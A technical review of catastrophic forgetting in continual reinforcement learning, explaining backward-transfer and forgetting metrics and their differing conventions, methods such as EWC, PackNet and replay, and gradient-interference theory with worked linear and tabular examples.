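# Catastrophic forgetting and backward transfer in continual reinforcement learning

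## Background: learning tasks in sequence and measuring what is lost

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. It is a central problem in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error while its tasks or surroundings change. For example, a simulated robot arm that learns to close a tap and then trains on pushing a block may no longer be able to close the tap. Researchers usually express the loss as backward transfer, the change in performance on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. A negative value means that performance on the earlier task got worse.

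### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent is trained to find a policy of high value. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formulates this problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward function and a distribution of starting states.

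Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can learn from, as Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. It discards the data after each round of updates because the policy that produced them has since changed. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from data produced by other or older policies. It stores this data in a replay buffer, which typically discards the oldest items first when full. Unlike an on-policy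 agent, an off-policy agent therefore still has some of the old task's data for a while after it moves to a new task.

### The sequential setting

In principle, any part of the decision process may change at any time. Most experiments simplify this by training the agent on a sequence of tasks, each of which stays fixed during its training period. Tasks may differ in their reward function, in how the environment responds to actions, or in both. The usual baseline is sequential fine-tuning, which trains the same network on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting.

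It matters whether the agent knows which task it faces, because the same state can call for different actions. With the gripper above a block, one task may require a push and another a lift. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in which the agent sees only twelve numbers, the positions of the gripper and of the relevant objects. These numbers don't identify the task, so the benchmark gives each task its own output layer, or head, on top of layers that all tasks share. When the agent trains on a new task, an old task's head stays the same, and only the shared layers beneath it can change.

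Knowing which task an input belongs to makes the problem easier, and the difference is clearest in image classification. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) splits the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In multi-head evaluation, the network is given the task, so for an image from the last task it only has to choose between 8 and 9. In single-head evaluation, it must choose among all ten digits, which means distinguishing digits that never appeared in the same task. Chaudhry and colleagues consider single-head evaluation much harder and closer to practice.

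Reinforcement learning studies also differ in how they tell the agent which task it faces. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents on sequences of ten Atari games and had them infer the current game from the observations. Giving the agents the true label instead improved performance only modestly. In *LIBERO*, a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave the policy a written instruction. Performance did not change significantly when they replaced the instruction with a bare string such as "Task 5", so in their experiments the instruction seems to have served as little more than a label.

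When the task is known, a method can avoid forgetting by construction. The experiments in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assume known task boundaries and identities, and most of the methods compared there have zero forgetting because they store the parameters learned for each task. This result is not evidence that a shared network can retain several skills.

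### Origin of the term

The problem first drew attention in research on models of human memory. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits two papers with raising it, one by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and one by Ratcliff in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five trials of this new training, accuracy on the old sums had fallen to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right.

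Some forgetting was expected, because people who learn a second list of word pairs also gradually forget part of the first. The network's forgetting was called "catastrophic" because it was so fast and complete. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting of well-learned items across several network models. None of the modifications he tried eliminated it, including one that gave the network prior knowledge.

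French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the network's use of a single set of shared weights for everything it knows. Sharing weights lets the network generalize, but it also means that new training changes weights on which old answers depend. He treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of the older trade-off between stability and plasticity, in which a learner must be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep what it has learned. Freezing all the weights, for example, would give perfect stability but prevent learning. Pan and colleagues add scalability as a further requirement, since an agent with unlimited memory could store all its data and train a separate model for every task.

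### The performance matrix and backward transfer

The measure now in general use comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who worked on image classification. Each time the learner finishes a task, they test it on all T tasks in the sequence. The results fill a square matrix R, in which R[i,j] is the performance on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entry R[j,j] is the score on a task just after its own training, and the last row holds the scores at the end of the whole sequence. Backward transfer is the average difference between the two, over every task except the last:

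BWT = (1/(T−1)) × sum over j<T of (R[T,j] − R[j,j])

Backward transfer excludes the last task because no task follows it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate large negative backward transfer with catastrophic forgetting. Backward transfer can also be positive if later training improves an earlier skill.

In reinforcement learning, the entries are usually success rates, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches its goal. Scores that are sums of rewards must first be put on a common scale, because a thousand points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, for instance, scaled each Atari score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, and capped it at 1.

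Take an invented sequence of three tasks with these success rates:

| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on task 1 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Training on task 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – |
| Training on task 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Performance on task 1 fell from 0.9 to 0.2, a change of −0.7, and performance on task 2 fell from 0.8 to 0.5, a change of −0.3. BWT is the mean of these two changes, −0.5. Forgetting is the drop in performance between the end of a task's own training and a later test. It is 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the three tasks, an average of 0.33. Mean final performance, the average of the bottom row, is 0.47.

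The average score just after training is 0.8, and subtracting the average forgetting of 0.33 gives the mean final performance of 0.47. Backward transfer should be reported with a measure of performance, because an agent can have a BWT of zero without learning any task well. For example, an agent that reached only 0.47 on every task and lost nothing afterwards would have the same mean final performance and a BWT of zero. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, on rotated images of digits, using a small separate network for each task gave a BWT of zero but an average accuracy of only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for their own method.

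Two further measures deal with the learning of new tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence as the score of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the score that the sequential learner reaches on the newest task. Forward transfer, the effect of earlier training on a later task, has several definitions that share little beyond the name:

- Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test each task just before its own training begins and subtract the score of an untrained network.
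- Wołczyk and colleagues compare learning curves. If A is the average success rate over the course of training in the sequence, and B the same average for an agent that learns the task alone from scratch, forward transfer is (A − B)/(1 − B). With A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 that gives 0.2.
- Liu and colleagues average the success rate over eleven checkpoints during training and subtract nothing, so a network that simply learns fast from scratch also scores well.

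### Conventions that change the number

The same matrix can yield quite different figures, and the differences have misled readers. The simplest difference is the divisor. Wołczyk and colleagues average forgetting over all T tasks, including the last, whose forgetting is zero by definition, while the formula for BWT divides by T − 1. This is why the example gave 0.33 with the first divisor and 0.5 with the second. Dividing by T instead of T − 1 makes the figure a third smaller with three tasks, but only 5% smaller with twenty.

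Clipping gains to zero makes a bigger difference. Pan and colleagues define the forgetting of each task as the drop in its score, or zero if the score rises. If one earlier task falls by 0.3 and another rises by 0.3, BWT is 0, but average forgetting under the clipped measure is 0.15. Both figures are defensible, because the gain offsets the loss on average, but a robot that has lost one skill and improved another has still forgotten something. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware classifiers, defines forgetting as the negative part of BWT. Gains and losses therefore cancel before the clipping, and the same two tasks would show no forgetting.

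Clipping also makes noise look like forgetting. Nolle and colleagues estimate success rates from 30 test episodes, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 when the true rate is one half. An agent that forgets nothing will therefore show small rises on some tasks and small falls on others. These can cancel in a signed average, but a measure that clips each task counts only the falls, so the measured forgetting is slightly above zero.

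Another choice is which earlier score to compare with the final one. BWT uses the score just after a task's own training, while Chaudhry and colleagues use the best score at any earlier point. In their example, a task's accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages of training, so it drops by 0.3 from the best score and 0.2 from the first. They prefer the larger figure because it includes the loss of the improvement that the second task had brought to the first. The drawback is that the best of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance, which overstates forgetting. Definitions that use the best score also differ in whether they count the final test when finding it. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) counts it, so forgetting can never be negative, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues leave it out and allow values down to −1.

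The most confusing case is "negative backward transfer", or NBT, the forgetting score of the LIBERO benchmark. Despite the name, a higher value is worse. With K tasks, and c[τ,k] for the success rate on task k after training on task τ, the score for one task is

NBT_k = (1/(K−k)) × sum over τ from k+1 to K of (c[k,k] − c[τ,k])

and the benchmark's NBT is the sum of these scores divided by K. The reversed sign is easy to correct for. It is easier to miss that the formula averages the drop over every later stage of training, where BWT looks only at the end. In the three-task example, task 1 had dropped by 0.3 after the second task and by 0.7 after the third, so its NBT is 0.5. Task 2 has only one later test and an NBT of 0.3. For the last task the formula divides zero by zero. Counting that term as zero and dividing by three gives an overall NBT of 0.27. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot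 Learning* (2026) defines the score only for tasks before the last, and an average over those two tasks gives 0.40. Changing the sign of BWT would have given 0.50.

Liu and colleagues also keep the best checkpoint from each task's training and use its success rate as c[k,k], which again may favour a score that is high by chance. Their agents learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, here from 50 human demonstrations per task, rather than from reward. An NBT from LIBERO therefore often describes forgetting in imitation learning and may not carry over to learning from reward.

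Later work has used the abbreviation NBT for other measures. In *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), NBT is BWT with the sign changed. In *RIFAR* (2026), it stands for "normalized backward transfer". Normalizing is useful because a policy whose success rate falls from 10% to zero has lost everything, yet its plain NBT is only 0.1. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of large networks that turn images and instructions into robot actions, divides by the initial success rate, so that 1 means complete forgetting. *GeCo-SRT* (2026) also divides by the initial success rate, but its printed formula reverses the subtraction and gives −1 for complete forgetting, while the accompanying text describes lower values as better. Readers therefore have to check the reported values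 against the success rates to tell whether higher or lower means less forgetting.

The order of the indices also varies between papers. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the task first and the training stage second. They also report BWT in percentage points, so their −13.93 for a language model would be about −0.14 on the scale used here. Nolle and colleagues also describe R[i,j] as the performance on task i after learning task j, but they print Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, which needs the opposite order, so the description is probably a mistake.

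All of these measures can miss losses that training later repairs. If an agent cycles through its tasks several times, it may forget and relearn a task in every cycle, yet look stable at the end. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), which studies such cycles, raises this objection to end-of-training scores and also averages scores from evaluations throughout training. A low score can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes early work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that many recovered the old material very quickly. Later studies showed that networks do not always recover so easily.

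### Weight protection, parameter isolation and replay

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) leaves the network whole and makes its important weights harder to move. After training on task A, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimate how much each weight matters to that task, and then train on task B with a penalty added to the loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + sum over i of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is large when a small change in the weight would greatly alter the network's outputs. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more. Each further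 task adds another penalty, and the basic method has to store a set of old weights and importances for each task. The agent forgets if the penalty is too weak and cannot learn if it is too strong. Nolle and colleagues tried several settings with a PPO agent that learned four parking manoeuvres in sequence, and the best only raised BWT from −0.904 to −0.764.

PackNet (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) gives each task its own weights inside one network, an approach known as parameter isolation. After training on a task, it sets the smallest weights in each layer to zero, typically 50% or 75% of those the task could change. It then briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy and freezes them. The next task trains only the freed weights but can also use the frozen ones. A stored mask records which weights belong to which task, and at test time the network switches off the weights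 added for later tasks. Once a task's weights are frozen, performance on it no longer changes, which rules out both forgetting and positive backward transfer. The method needs to be told which task it is facing at test time so that it can select the mask, and it eventually runs out of free weights. The masks take little storage. A 562-megabyte network grew to 595 megabytes when it held four image-classification tasks, compared with 2,173 megabytes for four separate networks.

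Experience replay trains on stored past experience along with, or in place of, new experience, so old tasks keep contributing to the updates. A first-in-first-out buffer eventually loses the early tasks, whereas reservoir sampling keeps a fixed-size uniform random sample of everything seen so far. The agent can learn from the stored rewards again or use behavioural cloning to reproduce its earlier actions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used stored examples to constrain training, replacing any update that would raise the loss on an old task's examples with the nearest one that would not. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that mixing data from all tasks prevents forgetting, but considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of experience to store and replay would grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

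## Theory: how training on a new task changes an old policy

### The effect of one gradient step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss L_B(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on task B, and its gradient g_B points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η g_B

where η is the step size. Task A appears nowhere in this rule, but A uses the same weights, so its loss changes as well. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at one point, gives the change:

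L_A(θ′) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + (η²/2) (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B)

The vector g_A is the gradient of A's loss, and the matrix H_A holds the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For small steps the first term normally dominates, because η² is much smaller than η. The change in A's loss is then approximately minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. A step for B therefore lowers A's loss if the gradients point in similar directions, raises it if they point in opposing directions, and has no first-order effect if they are at right angles.

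Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this dot product "interference", whether its effect is helpful or harmful. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference between states could not extrapolate at all, because nothing it learned in one state would affect its output in another.

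For a squared-error loss, ½(output − target)², the dot product splits into three factors:

g_A · g_B = (error on A) × (error on B) × (overlap)

Each error is the output minus the target. The overlap is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs. It measures how much a weight change that moves one output also moves the other. In a linear model, it is the dot product of the two inputs. When the overlap is positive, training on B helps A if both outputs are too low or both are too high, and hurts A if one is too low and the other too high.

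An agent usually stops training on task A near a minimum of A's loss, where g_A is close to zero. The first-order term is then negligible, so the effect of a step for B depends mainly on the curvature term. Curvature cannot be negative at a minimum, so the step can raise A's loss or leave it unchanged, but not lower it. One step does very little damage, but training on B takes thousands. Once the weights have left A's minimum, g_A is no longer zero, and the first-order term usually raises A's loss too. If the weights move by Δ in total, A's loss rises by about ½ ΔᵀH_AΔ, so the damage depends on how far B moves the weights and how sharply A's loss curves in those directions. The EWC penalty has the same form, with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix in place of H_A.

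How far the weights move depends on more than the two tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting in these models also varies with the model's capacity, the amount of data, and the learning rates of both the original training and the later fine-tuning.

### A linear example

All of this happens in a model with just two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has a single input, (1, 0), with target 1, and training from zero weights gives (1, 0). Task B has a single input, (1, 1), with target 0, but the model initially outputs 1. Gradient descent can only move the weights along B's input, so it lowers both by the same amount until the output reaches 0, at weights (0.5, −0.5). The output on A has then dropped from 1 to 0.5, although the weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks.

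The expansion explains the change in A's loss at each step. With a step size of 0.1, the first step for B moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1). A's gradient was zero before this step, so only the curvature term contributes to the 0.005 rise in A's loss. At the second step, A's output is already too low while B's is still too high. The dot product of the two tasks' gradients is −0.08, and A's loss rises by another 0.011, mostly from the first-order term.

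Returning to A repairs its output but partly undoes B. If training keeps alternating, the weights approach the shared solution:

| After training on | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| A | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

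*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyzes linear models trained on a sequence of tasks. Training on a task projects the current weights onto the set of weights that solve it. If all the tasks share a solution, each projection brings the weights closer to that solution, but the model can still forget earlier tasks. The paper constructs task sequences on which forgetting is as large as it can be.

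In the table, A's error halves with each cycle because the two inputs are 45 degrees apart. If the angle is φ, the error on A after the first round of B is proportional to sin φ × cos φ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so tasks of intermediate similarity are forgotten most. Inputs at right angles do not overlap, so training on B does not affect A. Nearly parallel inputs overlap almost completely, but if the tasks share a solution, learning A nearly solves B, and training on B then changes little. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding result for linear tasks with many inputs.

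Experience replay of A's one example also leads to (1, −1), and without repeated visits to A. The stored example does nothing at first, because A's error is zero and so is its gradient. It starts to pull only after B has moved the weights. Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026), in *Neural Succession*, derive how much replay a single step needs. If old data make up a share q of the loss and the gradients oppose each other, the step leaves A's loss no higher, to first order, only if

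q ≥ |g_A · g_B| / (|g_A|² + |g_A · g_B|)

At (0.9, −0.1) this share is 89%, and at (0.75, −0.25) it is 67%. An agent that weights both tasks equally and takes very small steps will therefore forget for a while. A's output falls to about 0.73 before climbing back to 1, so end-of-training scores don't show the loss. Dipu and colleagues stress that their formula holds for one step and can't be used to work out how much an agent must store. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) found that, in small networks that learn to copy a fixed "teacher" network, forgetting fell as replay became more frequent.

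Replay cannot help if no set of weights solves both tasks. Suppose B has the same input as A, (1, 0), but its target is 0 instead of 1. No weights can produce both outputs. Training on both tasks equally settles at 0.5, which is wrong for each, and alternating between them moves the output back and forth indefinitely. This is task conflict, which differs from forgetting in that joint training also fails. A drop in A's score after training on B could come from either, which is one reason to compare sequential agents with a jointly trained one.

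A task label can give conflicting tasks a joint solution, but the agent can still forget A on the way to it. If we add a second input that is 0 during A and 1 during B, the conflicting tasks have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with targets 1 and 0. This is the original example, and the weights (1, −1) solve both tasks.

Later training can also improve performance on an old task, which is called positive backward transfer. Suppose training on A stopped early, at (0.5, 0), and B has input (1, 1) and target 1.5. Both outputs are then too low, and training on B moves the weights to (1, 0.5), which raises A's output from 0.5 to 1. The gain depends on training on A being unfinished. If the weights had reached (1, 0) first, training on B would have raised A's output to 1.25, past its target. When an agent is trained to convergence on every task, later training has little room to lower the loss on old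 tasks, but the success rate can still improve because loss and success rate do not always move together.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A reinforcement learning agent can lose a skill in more ways than a supervised learner because it partly generates its own training data and targets, which are fixed in supervised learning.

Many agents choose actions directly from a critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of action a in state s. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest estimate. Under this rule, an agent's success rate can fall sharply even when the critic's loss barely changes. Suppose the estimates are 1.00 for pushing and 0.98 for lifting, and training on another task lowers the first by 0.03. The squared error is only 0.0009, but the agent now lifts instead of pushing. If both estimates had fallen by 0.5, the error would be hundreds of times larger, but the agent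 would still push. Narrow gaps are common because a wrong move often delays the agent by only a step or two, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a delay of one step lowers the value by only 1%. Small changes also add up over an episode. An agent that needs 50 correct choices in a row succeeds about 61% of the time if it makes each with probability 0.99, but only about 8% of the time if that probability is 0.95.

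The flip can also happen without a value function. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a policy that outputs its highest-scoring token. When the scores drift, the policy's answer can change from right to wrong.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning can spread an error from one state to others because it computes its targets from the agent's own estimates. Without waiting for the episode to end, it moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state, which is known as bootstrapping. Suppose three states in a row lead to a goal worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Their correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If training on task B raises the last estimate from 1 to 2, the next update on task A data gives the middle state a target of 1.8, and after that the first state gets a target of 1.62, even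 though training on B never touched either state. Unlike a stored example in supervised learning, which contains the right answer, a stored transition contains only a reward and a next state, so the agent has to get the next state's value from a network that may already have forgotten it. Replaying the middle state alone would therefore train its estimate towards 1.8 instead of 0.9.

Bootstrapping can also make the damage hard to detect, because the TD error on old data, the gap between an estimate and its target, can stay small even when the old values have changed. If training on B shifts the estimates for a stretch of states by the same amount, their targets shift by almost as much. With γ at 0.99, a shift of 1 changes the TD error by only 0.01.

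Bengio and colleagues looked at how bootstrapping affects interference. For two states x and y, the dot product of their loss gradients is the TD error at x, times the TD error at y, times the overlap of their value gradients. Neighbouring states in a game look alike, so their overlap tends to be positive, and an update at one then helps the other only if their TD errors have the same sign. In their example, there are no rewards and γ is 1. The value estimates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 along a path have errors of the same average size, but in the second sequence the errors alternate in sign, so any update corrects only half the states.

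Bengio and colleagues then trained networks on three Atari games and measured how much an update at one time step improved the estimates up to 30 steps before and after it. With Q-learning, a form of TD learning that uses the best next action in its target, the improvement was less than a tenth as large as when the network learned fixed targets from an already trained agent, and it faded faster with distance. Methods that relied less on bootstrapping gave neighbouring states more similar gradients. The researchers conclude that TD learning pushes networks towards memorizing states one by one, but they present the role of bootstrapping as a hypothesis and say the mechanism is not yet fully explained. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* likewise describes value-based agents as updating almost like a lookup table, whereas networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust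 action probabilities directly, change their policy more at states other than the one being updated.

Bengio and colleagues measured interference between states of one task. Low interference there is weak evidence about how much an agent will forget when a second task trains the same network for a million steps, so their results don't show that value-based agents should forget less. Even a real lookup table can forget, as Graham's experiments below illustrate.

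The agent's own behaviour causes further trouble, because its policy determines which states it sees. A robot arm that has switched from closing a tap to pushing a block no longer moves towards the tap. When it returns to the old task, it gathers experience away from the tap, where it seldom receives the reward that would correct its estimates. This problem did not arise in the linear model, because returning to A always supplied the input (1, 0).

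Replay lets an agent train on states from an old task, but the agent can no longer act in them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is offline reinforcement learning, which means learning without further interaction. The network may come to overestimate an action that the stored data do not contain. An agent still working on the task would try the action, get less than it expected and lower the estimate, but an agent that has moved on to another task cannot make this correction. Zhang and colleagues also note that a task with large rewards produces large errors and therefore large gradients, so replayed tasks that already earn high rewards can outweigh a new task whose rewards are still small. They measured both effects on robot tasks, but the argument does not depend on those measurements.

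### Forgetting in a table of values

A table can forget, even though catastrophic forgetting is usually blamed on shared weights. In tabular Q-learning, the agent stores one number for each state-action pair, and each update changes only the number for that pair. The overlap between two different entries is therefore zero, and the overlap of an entry with itself is one.

In a table, forgetting happens when two tasks need different values in the same entry. Suppose turning left at a junction leads towards the goal in task A and has a value of 0.9, but leads away from the goal in task B and has a value of 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit during B closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 20 visits the entry is about 0.20. Bootstrapping then spreads the change to the states that lead to the junction. This is the same task conflict as in the linear example, since one number cannot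 be both 0.9 and 0.1. Giving each task its own table, or adding a task label to the state, would remove the forgetting completely. A neural network can forget for this reason too, but it can also lose values for states that B never visits.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that appeared online in August 2026, Graham (2023) used a table to study whether the similarity between two tasks predicts how much an agent forgets. Earlier work on supervised learning in neural networks had found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, as in the linear example. Graham looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in a setting simple enough to inspect.

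Each task was a maze-like graph. The agent had to get from the westernmost node to the easternmost in as few steps as possible, and the fastest route led through a shortcut in the middle. Graham generated the graphs from Voronoi diagrams, which divide a plane into cells around a set of points. He kept the outer points fixed and moved the inner ones by controlled amounts, which changed the shortcut but not the rim. The graphs had 3, 5 or 15 inner points, and there were 100 trials. In each trial, an agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original graph and then, with the same table, for 2,500 on an altered one. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute difference between the number of steps the agent took on the original graph before and after training on the altered one.

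Similarity was harder to measure. The natural measure is graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, but it took too much computation. Graham instead normalized and averaged two substitutes. The Wasserstein distance compared the distributions of cell areas, and the Hausdorff distance measured how far the nodes of one graph lay from the nearest nodes of the other. Neither directly measures the connections between nodes, which are what matter to an agent that counts steps.

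Most differences were small, but some were thousands of steps, up to about 7,000. Results varied most on the smallest graphs. On the two smaller graph sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, fell to about half that level as similarity decreased, then rose again for very different tasks. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in supervised learning. On the largest graphs, average forgetting stayed flat across similarity levels. Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity and suggests that similarity and task size may act together.

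This null result is weak evidence that similarity does not matter. Few pairs were very similar or very different, and taking the absolute value counts improvement as forgetting. The test was also noisy because the agent sampled its actions with probabilities that depended on their values. Under the thesis's settings, even an agent with a perfectly learned table would do badly far from the goal. Twenty steps away, it would step forward only about 1.3 times as often as back, so it would wander a good deal even before forgetting anything.

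Dipu and colleagues found a much clearer relationship in image classifiers. Before training on a new task, they measured how well the network's existing features already supported it. Across 20 ordered pairs of two-class image tasks, this score had a correlation of −0.79 with later forgetting, so better-supported tasks caused less forgetting. On three sets of tasks from a larger image collection, the correlations were far weaker, between −0.05 and 0.38. Their measure reflects what the network has learned, while Graham's describes the shape of the maze. They also show how noise in a similarity measure, or a narrow range of similarities, weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. These results don't settle the question for reinforcement learning, where the tasks, the measure and the test all differ.

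### How much an agent would have to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study what a learner needs in order never to forget. Under their very general definitions, each task has a set of acceptable weights, determined by a criterion such as a maximum error. After t tasks, an optimal learner must hold weights that lie in all t sets. It may carry its current weights and any other information, such as stored data or importance estimates, from one task to the next. It must succeed on every sequence of tasks from some permitted collection.

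In the linear example, the acceptable weights for A are all those with w₁ = 1, whatever w₂ is. Sequential fine-tuning keeps only one point on that line, (1, 0), so training on B has no information that w₂ was free to change while w₁ was not. A future task might need any point on the line, so a learner that must handle every possible future task has to store the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More exactly, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one representative of every group of equivalent solutions that past tasks have not ruled out. Their proof assumes that the permitted tasks are varied enough for some sequence of them to single out each group. If future tasks were known to be of one narrow kind, the learner could store less.

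A task can be remembered perfectly without keeping all its data. A's one example, "input (1, 0), target 1", describes the line completely. For noiseless linear tasks with d weights, Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that d examples are enough to recover a task's solution, and that a full matrix of importances, with about d² entries, can also eliminate forgetting. EWC keeps only the diagonal of such a matrix, which works in the example because it protects w₁ and leaves w₂ free. But if A's input were (1, 1), EWC would protect both weights separately when only their sum matters, and B could not raise one while lowering the other. Knoblauch and colleagues see such losses as a reason why replay tends to beat methods that penalize weight changes, since stored data approximate the set of acceptable weights, while a penalty has to assume its shape.

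Their other theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable weights can be any polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They argue that even linear models meet this condition, but that example is less convincing than the general theorem. If a linear model must keep each error below a limit, its acceptable weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and a learner that has kept the whole list can find a common solution efficiently by linear programming. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, and ordinary task sequences may be much easier.

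Parts of this carry over to reinforcement learning. The criterion could be a success rate above 90%, and the argument about sets works for any kind of task. But it assumes that a common solution exists, so it doesn't cover tasks that conflict. The proofs also assume that each task is a fixed distribution of inputs and answers that the learner receives whole. A reinforcement learning agent receives only the transitions that its own policy produces. It can keep all of them and still lack perfect memory in Knoblauch and colleagues' sense, because the stored data may not show which other policies would have worked.

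### When replay makes forgetting worse

Replaying all the old data solves the linear example, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved that replaying only a little of it can make forgetting worse. This can happen even under favourable conditions: a linear model with more weights than any one task can determine, data without noise, a solution that all tasks share, and training on each task until its error is zero.

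Training a linear model on a new task can change its outputs on an old one. Suppose task A has two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), both with target 0, so weights of zero solve it. Task B has the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Starting from zero, training on B alone gives the weights (0, 0, 1). The output for A's first input is still 0, but the output for the second is now 1. If the agent instead stores the second input and replays it while training on B, the weights become (−0.5, −0.5, 1). The output for the stored input is then correct, but the output for the first input, which was correct without replay, is now −0.5.

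In this case the total squared error still falls, from 1 to 0.25. Now suppose the input (1, 0, 0) occurs in 100 earlier tasks and (1, 1, 1) in only one. Without replay, one task has an error of 1, so the average is about 0.01. With replay of the second input, the other 100 tasks each have an error of 0.25. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues use this kind of construction to show that replaying one badly chosen example can stop forgetting from fading as tasks accumulate, when it would have faded without replay. Replaying both inputs would have prevented this.

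Their stronger theorem shows that, for some pairs of tasks, replaying even a random sample of the first task increases forgetting on average. This can happen even when the number of stored examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. The angle between these tasks starts out small, where forgetting is low, and adding a few old examples to the second task increases forgetting by pushing the angle towards 45 degrees. They also show that replay cannot hurt if there would be no forgetting without it. For two tasks, replay does no harm, averaged over possible shared solutions, if the smallest angle between the sets of directions that the tasks leave free is at least 45 degrees.

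The effect also appears outside linear models, at least on a small scale. A network with one hidden layer, trained on tasks built like those in the proof, forgot more with a few replayed examples and less with many. When a network trained on handwritten digits learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying a couple of images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. Reinforcement learning agents normally store thousands of transitions, so this harm may be rare in practice. But the mechanism, in which protecting some states shifts the error to others, does not depend on the kind of task, and it could affect an agent that keeps only a few states from a long episode. The proofs do not cover reinforcement learning, because they need fixed targets.

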